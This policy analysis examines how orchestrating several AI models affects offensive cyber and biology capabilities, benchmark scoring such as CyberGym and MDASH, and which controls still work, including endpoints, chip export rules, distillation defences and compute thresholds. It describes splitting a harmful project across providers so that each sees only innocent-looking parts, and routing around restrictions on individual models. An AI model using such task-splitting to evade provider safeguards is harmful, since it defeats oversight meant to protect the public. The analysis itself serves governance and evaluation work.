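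AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's drop between the columns shows how short tests can mislead. It matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on the network, and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for security even when it was new. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

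AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long operation.

Irregular, a company that tests models' security abilities, leans towards the second explanation. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models trail closed ones less in basic knowledge than in reliability over long operations and recovery from setbacks. If so, a group of models that check each other's work might help with what open models lack. It might also make things worse, since every handover is another chance to lose track of the task.

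JiSi's gain of roughly four months can't be subtracted from AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, because JiSi's gain was measured on short questions and AISI's lag describes models working alone. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the first joint assessment of that model, gives some reason to doubt that they will, since it places Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

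### Combined systems on security tests

A security test of a combined system can support three different conclusions, and each needs its own comparison:

- The group adds nothing if its best public member does as well alone on the same budget.
- It adds something if it beats that member but stays below the restricted model.
- It equals the restricted model if the two come out level under the same conditions, on tasks hard enough to separate the restricted model from public ones.

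Anthropic claimed in its June defence that single public models could already find the vulnerabilities in question, so the defence didn't depend on groups. If a group of public models can do more than any one of them, safety tests of each model alone understate what someone using several can do. But the group would have to match the restricted model before people who can assemble it could get the same ability without access to that model.

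Most of the published scores come from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The system gets the vulnerable program and a description of the vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. This takes real skill, but it is a much smaller task than a 32-step attack.

Microsoft's MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some look for faults, others argue about whether a suspected fault is real, and others test it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym in May using only generally available models. The next entry, about five points lower, was Anthropic's Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test*.

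MDASH therefore beat a restricted model on CyberGym, but that model scored only 1.3 points above GPT-5.5. The two are further apart on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* judges the April version of Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. On many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, both models scored too close to the maximum for this difference to show, and some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. A group of models can outscore Mythos Preview on a test that hardly separates it from a public model and still lack whatever capabilities led Anthropic to restrict it.

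Microsoft concludes that the system around the models contributes much of the performance, and its explanation of two Windows faults that MDASH found supports that view. The evidence for each fault was scattered across distant parts of the code, and a process with separate stages could connect those parts where a single pass would probably fail. But one model could also work through the stages in turn. Running MDASH with the same model in every role would separate the benefit of the stages from the benefit of mixing models.

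MDASH also found all 21 faults that Microsoft had planted in a private program, with no false alarms. No model could have seen that program in training, so the result is cleaner evidence of skill than a public benchmark score. It is evidence that MDASH is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show that MDASH equals Mythos.

#### Three scores for one system

In August, Microsoft added a smaller model of its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to handle up to 90% of MDASH's work, and left the hardest tasks to GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced a score of 96% on CyberGym. They later gave the same system's scores under two stricter rules:

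| What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|
| Any crash, even from a different fault | 96% |
| At least one of several attempts triggers the known fault | 90.4% |
| The one attempt that the system submits triggers the known fault | 86.3% |

The choice of scoring rule changes MDASH's score by almost ten points, and its lead over Mythos in May was only about five. The announcement's chart shows MDASH's 96% beside the scores of four other models, which range from 83.2% to 85.6%. If the best of those four had earned its score under the strictest rule, MDASH's lead under that rule would be 0.7 points rather than about ten.

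This makes Fugu-Cyber's 86.9% hard to interpret. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* calls the system comparable to Mythos Preview, but doesn't state the scoring rule, name the models in the pool or compare the system with the best of them. The company's commentary is more cautious than its chart, warning that models used on their own raise false alarms and that companies need security experts and careful checking to get results from them.

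The security company TrendAI claims a still higher score in *Ranked First on CyberGym*, 97% against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Its system uses seven models from four developers, with the older and publicly available Opus 4.6 as the main model. About 30% of the system's successes involved only conventional testing software and no language model. The system also stores what worked on one task and reuses it on related ones. TrendAI developed the system over 60 rounds.

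TrendAI's result is strong evidence that good engineering can make up for a weaker model on known faults of this kind, but it is little evidence about mixing models. A library of past successes also may not help much with an unfamiliar target.

#### Two open-weight models

All the systems with known members in these CyberGym results use closed models. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, security researcher Noah Lebovic (2026) ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, separately on ten simulated break-ins and credited the pair with the better result on each. By that measure, the pair matched Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest models on general sale.

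Taking the better result afterwards is reasonable here because anyone can check whether a break-in succeeded. The pair had twice as many tokens as Opus, which Lebovic defends by noting that a full set of DeepSeek runs cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for Opus.

He doesn't compare the pair with two runs of GLM 5.1, the stronger of the two models, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the second model. Ten scenarios is also a very small sample. The result suggests that open models can complement each other in security work, but it gives no grounds for ranking them with Mythos.

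More realistic tests are possible. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents, including their own multi-agent system, with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An institute could instead test whether a group of models matches a restricted model by running both, along with the group's best member, on "The Last Ones" with the same budget. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 60% and the group's is 30%, each would need about 42 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

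### Biology

Evidence about software doesn't settle what groups of models can do in biology, and AISI says its cyber tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The nearest evidence in Sakana AI's results comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where Fugu-Ultra sends most biology and chemistry questions to Gemini. This shows that the orchestrator can recognise a question's subject and pick the right model for it, but not that the system could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

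Orchestration may bring smaller gains in biology than in software security. A computer can test a suspected software fault in seconds, so a security system can make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works. A biological experiment needs materials, equipment, skilled people and often days or weeks. Without a quick test, a group of models has to rely on its members' judgement of each other's answers. Orchestration could still help with the reading and planning that are part of any scientific project, since two reports on the same question did improve the final answer in Thomas's test. Experiments are needed to measure the net effect.

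Trials in which volunteers work with a single model can't show how much several models would help together. Suppose researchers give one group of volunteers a model and another group only web search, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task. The difference measures the help from that model. Two models could help more, since each may supply information that the other lacks, or less, since the second may lead the volunteer to abandon a correct answer.

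A trial of combinations would need separate groups of volunteers with web search alone, the best public model, and several public models. Testing whether the combination matches the restricted model would require a fourth group with access to that model. To detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% with 80% power, each group would need about 200 people, or 800 across all four.

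## Which controls still work when no single provider is needed?

A provider can refuse a customer, a government can refuse a licence, and a supplier can refuse to sell chips. Combining models changes which of these controls still work. If the combined models are closed, every request goes to a provider that can refuse it. No provider can refuse requests to open-weight models running on the user's own machines, so controls have to act earlier, on the weights before their release or on the chips that train and run the models.

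### Providers' endpoints

A closed model keeps its safeguards when it is combined with other models. If an orchestrator sends Opus 4.8 one step of a larger job, Anthropic can still refuse that step, and OpenAI and Google can refuse the steps sent to their models.

But each company sees only the requests that reach its own endpoint. If an orchestrator divides a twelve-request job equally among Anthropic and two other providers, Anthropic's records hold only four of the requests, which makes it harder to recognise a harmful project split into innocent-looking parts. Research has found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model has its own safeguards.

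The provider also may not know who the customer is, because a request sent through an intermediary comes from the intermediary's account. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that models' capabilities reach the world partly through firms that build products on providers' endpoints. Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information crossing borders, so they fit this arrangement badly.

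Providers could require intermediaries to pass on their customers' identities, or could compare records with each other. Both measures would restore some of the providers' lost visibility into customers' activity, but would reduce customers' privacy. Comparing records would also reveal to competitors how each provider's customers use its models. Neither measure would help much when closed and open-weight models are combined, because the closed providers see only their own share of the work and the open-weight models may run on a machine that no provider can inspect.

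### Orchestration services

Fugu and Fusion are endpoints too, so a government can regulate them like other endpoints. Their operators are in some ways better placed than the model providers to notice misuse. Sakana AI's system has the customer's original request, the plan, the instructions to each worker and the final answer, while each worker's provider has only a fragment of the job. A regulator could require the operator to check its customers, keep a complete record of each job and cut off customers who misuse the service.

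The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the American debate pays too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, endpoints, identity systems and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise describes the firms that provide access as often the best placed to act. Both arguments are strong for systems that customers rent, but not for systems in which customers run the orchestrator and the models themselves.

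Fugu's hidden routing makes outside oversight harder. Sakana AI reports each request's tokens and cost but not which models handled it, so a customer can't check whether a particular request went to a suspended model.

Sakana AI currently charges the underlying model's rate when only one model is active in basic Fugu, so the bill gives a clue to which model was used. That clue will disappear on 5 January 2027, when the company starts charging fixed rates whichever models Fugu uses. Large customers can negotiate their own configuration. A regulator that needs more information could require Sakana AI to store its routing records and hand them over on request, without making it publish its method.

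Fugu, an intermediary, has been unavailable in the European Union since its launch, even to customers who can buy some of its underlying models directly.

An orchestration service also depends on its suppliers' terms. A supplier can raise its prices, forbid resale or close the account. The service's nationality can also affect its access. Sakana AI is a Japanese company, so under the June directive Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting it use Fable 5. Anthropic would not have needed a licence to let an American intermediary use the model itself, but the intermediary would have had to keep foreign customers from using it.

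#### Has the dependence only moved?

David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive, has presented Fugu as a way to route around restrictions on individual models. On its product page, the company promises protection from "vendor lock-in, API revocations, geopolitical turbulence, and sudden service cutoffs". This worry is widespread. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could cut off access from one day to the next, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

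Critics reply that the customer has only changed which company to depend on. A simple calculation shows how far each side is right. Suppose any one company has a 5% chance of cutting off a given customer in a year, and that these events are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the service in a year |
|---|---|
| One provider, used directly | 5% |
| Three interchangeable providers, own orchestrator | 0.0125% |
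| Three interchangeable providers, rented orchestrator | 5.01% |
| Rented orchestrator that can't work without one of its providers | 9.75% |

Having three interchangeable suppliers almost removes the risk of losing them all. But a customer who reaches them through a rented orchestrator can still lose access to the orchestrator, so the overall risk is about the same as with a single supplier. If the orchestrator also can't work without one particular model, as may be true of Fusion with Opus 4.8 as its synthesiser, losing either the orchestrator or that model cuts off the service.

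Companies may not act independently, since one government can order several of them to act on the same day. Fugu could also lose a single worker rather than the whole service, and Ha's claim is sound in that case if the other workers can do the missing one's job. The critics are right about Fugu as a whole, because its customers still need Sakana AI's consent.

Most open-weight models come from China. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. The US government cannot shut these models off, but the article suggests that they are subject to Chinese control instead. A company subject to American export rules may also break those rules through the way it works with a Chinese model. The article concludes that being able to switch between models does not solve the problem by itself, because American and Chinese models each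 carry their own legal risks.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's strategy with Huawei's in telecommunications. The developer gives the weights away and profits from customers' dependence on the products and services it sells around them. The comparison fits a customer who rents Kimi from a Chinese cloud company better than one who has downloaded it. A customer who has downloaded the model can keep using it, but may still depend on the developer for the next version.

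Users lose a working system overnight when a provider closes an endpoint, but if a developer stops publishing weights, they keep a system that slowly falls behind. This is the main reason not to treat all dependence as equal. Lawfare describes Fugu as one of several replies to the June directive. Another was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released the next day under a permissive licence and promoted as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware.

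### Open weights after release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasises that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The weights are ordinary files, so anyone who has them can make more copies and run them without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own download page, but not the copies on other people's computers. Releasing a patched version doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody has to install it.

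Licence terms still apply after a model is released, but they are a weaker control. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises companies to start with the licence, because developers increasingly write their own, and these can impose duties well beyond giving credit. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply, but a criminal group won't, and a developer can't sue users it can't identify. Some licences also impose very few conditions, such as GLM-5.2's MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model almost freely.

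Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, starts from the same loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". After a model's release, a control works only if the government can withhold something the user still needs. It can no longer withhold the weights, but a user who rents a model still needs a host, and a user who runs it at home still needs chips, electricity and later versions.

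A government has more power before a developer releases a model, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

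Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, which Washington can't do. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments were considering limits. The Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to them. Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. In October, Thorbecke interpreted Beijing's proposal in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* as a signal that Beijing could stop these exports, rather than a decision to stop them.

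If Beijing did stop it, today's open pools would keep working but become outdated. That might matter more to their users than any American measure, because the strongest models in these pools are Chinese. Any dangerous abilities those models already have would remain.

A licensing system for American developers would raise legal questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. International coordination is also legally uncertain. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds it open to interpretation how far existing multilateral export control standards apply to AI models.

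### Computing power

Model weights need chips to run, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Those rules barred Chinese companies from buying the chips but apparently left them able to rent time on them in other countries. Southeast Asia became one of the largest markets for these chips, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China was getting around the controls through the cloud. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists both remote access and smuggling as ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power.

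In mid-November 2026, BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

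The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 chip has 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to National Law Review (2026). Five racks of the newer GB200 system also exceed it. BIS adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive from one data centre, or from several that share work.

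The rule affects more people than the companies that sell chips:

- A data centre operator needs a licence if it starts using chips it already has for this purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule also reaches access through an intermediary.
- Operators that already serve covered companies above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.
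- Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use.
- Renting chips to train or supply models for covered companies also requires a licence above the limit, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A company elsewhere can't avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and selling the resulting model service to China.

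BIS makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, and decides on other licences case by case. The rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported. It also does not cover computing power for customers without ties to the listed countries. A company in Brazil or Germany can run an open pool at any scale under this rule, though many chip shipments to Brazil and four other countries now need a licence.

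The rule's legal basis is uncertain because it departs from BIS's long-standing view that cloud computing is a service outside its rules. Congress considered a bill to extend BIS's authority to remote access but has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS also surprised many in the industry by claiming that a 2023 rule already covered data centres that mainly served a Chinese company. As in June, Commerce is regulating remote services under laws about the movement of items.

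#### Training and running

The limit interferes with training a frontier model much more than with running one. An H100's 15,832 units correspond to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits each. The whole allowance of 12 million units is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16}=750{,}000\text{ trillion}=7.5\times10^{17}$$

operations per second. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that peak speed, or $3\times10^{17}$. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, would need

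$$\frac{10^{26}}{3\times10^{17}}\approx3.3\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}$$

or more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that, which is still far too slow for a company that wants to release a new model every six months.

Running a model is much lighter work. A model with $N$ weights performs about $2N$ operations for every token it processes. Take a model with a trillion weights, and assume that the machines achieve only 10% of their peak speed, since running a model often uses chips less efficiently than training:

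$$\frac{7.5\times10^{16}}{2\times10^{12}}=37{,}500\text{ tokens per second}$$

The same allowance could complete a million-token job in 27 seconds, or more than 3,000 such jobs in a day. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would run faster.

Memory isn't much of an obstacle either. At 4 bits per weight, a panel of three such models needs at least 21 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, under 3% of the number the rule allows without a licence. Some much weaker models don't need a data centre. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) describes open-weight models moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where no rule about renting chips applies.

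Limits on computing power still restrict how many people can use a model and how much computation it can use on each task. A company with ten million customers needs far more than 758 chips. These limits could also force a combined system to make fewer attempts or use smaller models, though they would rarely stop a small group from running a few strong models.

The rule will probably affect open pools mainly through the models that join them in the future. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers only temporarily. Kyle Chan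 of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen at first but thinks the change could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general can still impose costs and delays, especially controls on chipmaking machines, but that they no longer determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt open-weight models.

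#### Efforts against distillation

Closed providers can slow the next open models by making it harder for developers to train on the outputs of closed models. Anthropic said in September that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot AI. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits them to changes in the model's architecture.

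Chan expects these efforts to have an effect sooner than the computing limits. Developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training, which refine a model for particular tasks, and they repeat those stages for each interim release. Computing limits affect the long early stage that builds a model's basic abilities, so the results may not appear until the next flagship model.

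War on the Rocks objects that every AI lab uses distillation, often on its own models, and that nobody could technically enforce a ban. Even without a complete ban, providers can limit distillation by closing accounts that collect unusually large numbers of answers. Orchestration complicates this because a mixed pool routinely passes closed models' answers to open-weight models for the next step, and a busy intermediary sends a provider very large numbers of requests on behalf of many customers. The provider may struggle to distinguish this ordinary use from collection for training. It can ask the intermediary to identify its customers, or refuse to serve it.

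Even a perfect defence against distillation would protect only what closed models' outputs have not yet exposed, and it would not make any published model less capable.

### Training thresholds and small orchestrators

Several laws identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and counts later fine-tuning by the developer toward it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, also used $10^{26}$, with a minimum cost of $100 million, and covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer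 to California's law.

An orchestrator can fall far below these lines while directing models that are above them. The usual estimate of training computation is

$$C\approx6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The Conductor has 7 billion weights. If its base model learned from 20 trillion tokens, then

$$C\approx6\times(7\times10^9)\times(2\times10^{13})=8.4\times10^{23}$$

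which is about a twelfth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one.

Learning to orchestrate adds little. Suppose the training made 150,000 calls to workers, each with a trillion weights, and each call processed 10,000 tokens. At two operations per weight and token, the calls would take

$$150{,}000\times10{,}000\times2\times10^{12}=3\times10^{21}$$

operations. Even if a regulator counted the workers' computation during this training, the total would rise by less than half a percent.

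The result changes only if the regulator also counts the computation used to train the workers. Three workers that each took $5\times10^{25}$ operations to train would together exceed California's threshold, though none does alone. But SB 53 defines a frontier model as one foundation model, and the extra computation it counts is what a developer applies to an earlier model. Calling another company's finished model through an endpoint doesn't train or modify it, so on the ordinary reading nobody adds the three figures together. An orchestrator could still qualify if a company made it by fine-tuning a model already above the threshold, because the company might have to count the original training as well as its own.

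California law requires the developer that trained a frontier model to publish information about it and report serious safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. If an orchestrator calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, those two companies keep their duties for the models they trained. The company that built a small orchestrator doesn't become a frontier developer by calling them, and the law doesn't require anyone to assess what the models can do together.

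The EU regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Each model's provider must document it and, if it carries systemic risk, evaluate it and reduce that risk. A company that builds a system on someone else's model is a downstream provider, and its duties depend largely on what the system is for. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes responsible as the provider of a model it modifies if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Routing requests to a model and writing prompts for it both fall far below that threshold.

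Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. The criteria include how well the model performs, how many users it has and which tools it can use. If the Commission regarded worker models as an orchestrator's tools, it could argue that a small orchestrator with powerful workers qualifies. That would be a new use of the provision. Sakana AI sells Fugu as one model, which might help the argument, but an obvious objection is that the Act distinguishes models from systems.

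The automatic thresholds thus don't cover a small orchestrator, which is sensible because it can do little on its own. But this leaves a gap when its workers together have abilities that no developer has tested. In a closed pool, each worker's developer may at least have tested its own model. In an open pool, the developers may be beyond the law's reach, and the person who assembles the system may not have trained any model.

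### Regulating companies or whole systems

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that frontier AI regulation should apply to companies rather than individual models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. A company above the threshold would have to manage the risks of all its work, including any combined systems it builds. Whether the rules covered Sakana AI would depend on the company's size, so regulators would not need to decide whether Fugu is a model.

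Regulating companies that exceed a spending threshold works better for a company that both trains frontier models and runs groups of them than for a small company. A firm with a small budget can build a system from other companies' expensive models and stay under the threshold, just as a small orchestrator stays under a training threshold. Lowering the spending threshold would cover the firm, but also many ordinary software businesses. For an open pool on private machines, there may be no AI company to regulate.

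*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing duties among those who control each part of a system. It compares AI with cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and a bar may be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then causes harm. If the same approach were applied to a combined system, the developer would be responsible for testing a model before release, the host for checking its customers, whoever runs the orchestrator for its records and plans, and the user for what they do with the result.

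That division works without any threshold, and it gives the orchestrator's operator duties that match what it can see. Its weakness is that a combination can cause harm even when each party did its own part acceptably. Each could then blame another, unless the law makes somebody responsible for assessing the whole. When one person downloads released models and runs everything, the law can punish that person for causing harm, but no other operator can prevent it.

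A regulator could instead test complete systems for dangerous abilities and attach duties to the results. This comes closest to the concern because it measures what a system can do rather than how much computation produced its parts. But there would be many systems to test. Ten models can form 120 different panels of three, and if any of the ten can write the final answer, there are 1,200 systems, even without varying the prompts or tools. As noted earlier, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes 42 attempts per system, so testing them all would take 50,400 attempts.

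Before releasing a new model, its developer could test it alone and with a few of the strongest models already available, using a standard orchestrator. Evaluators don't have to test every combination. These tests would miss some unusual combinations, and the results would go out of date when the next strong model appeared, but they would tell the developer more about the likely effect of release than testing the model alone. For open weights, the tests can influence the release decision only if they happen before publication.

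Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Such a duty can delay a release or improve a model's safeguards, but it can't guarantee that users will keep those safeguards. A government would also struggle to enforce it against a developer abroad.

Others want to control what models produce. According to another Just Security essay, on model outputs, export policy has concentrated on chips and weights and largely ignored the text and code that users obtain from a model. An adversary with the weights can run and modify the model without restrictions, but one without them may still get harmful technical information through an endpoint. Output controls would apply to any orchestrated service, because its answers still reach the customer, but someone would have to judge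 enormous numbers of answers, some of them harmless on their own. The controls wouldn't work on a user who runs an open pool at home, because the answers don't cross a border and there is no operator to judge them.

The table compares the main controls by the kind of pool they have to deal with.

| Control | Closed pool | Mixed pool | Open pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' checks and withdrawal | Cover every request, but each provider sees only its share | Cover only the steps that closed models perform; withdrawal disables the system if it can't replace them | None from developers; a host can refuse, but customers can move or run the models themselves |
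| Rules for orchestration services | Strong if the service is rented, since its operator sees the whole job | Strong if rented; a self-hosted orchestrator leaves only the closed providers | No effect if the owner runs the orchestrator and models |
| Controls on publishing weights | Prevent closed models from becoming open | Limit future open members | Limit future members; can't recall existing ones |
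| Chip exports and remote access | Affect providers that rely on restricted hardware | Slow the training of some future open members | Slow future training and limit large-scale use, but allow small groups to run existing models |
| Efforts against distillation | Protect closed models' advantage | Complicated by intermediaries that pass answers between models | May slow new models; don't affect published ones |
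| Training-compute thresholds | Place duties on the workers' developers, rarely on a small orchestrator | Same, where the law reaches the open models' developers | May apply to developers before release, rarely to whoever combines the models |
| Tests of whole systems | Practical for services with a known operator | Practical if the operator discloses the members | Most useful before a new model's release |
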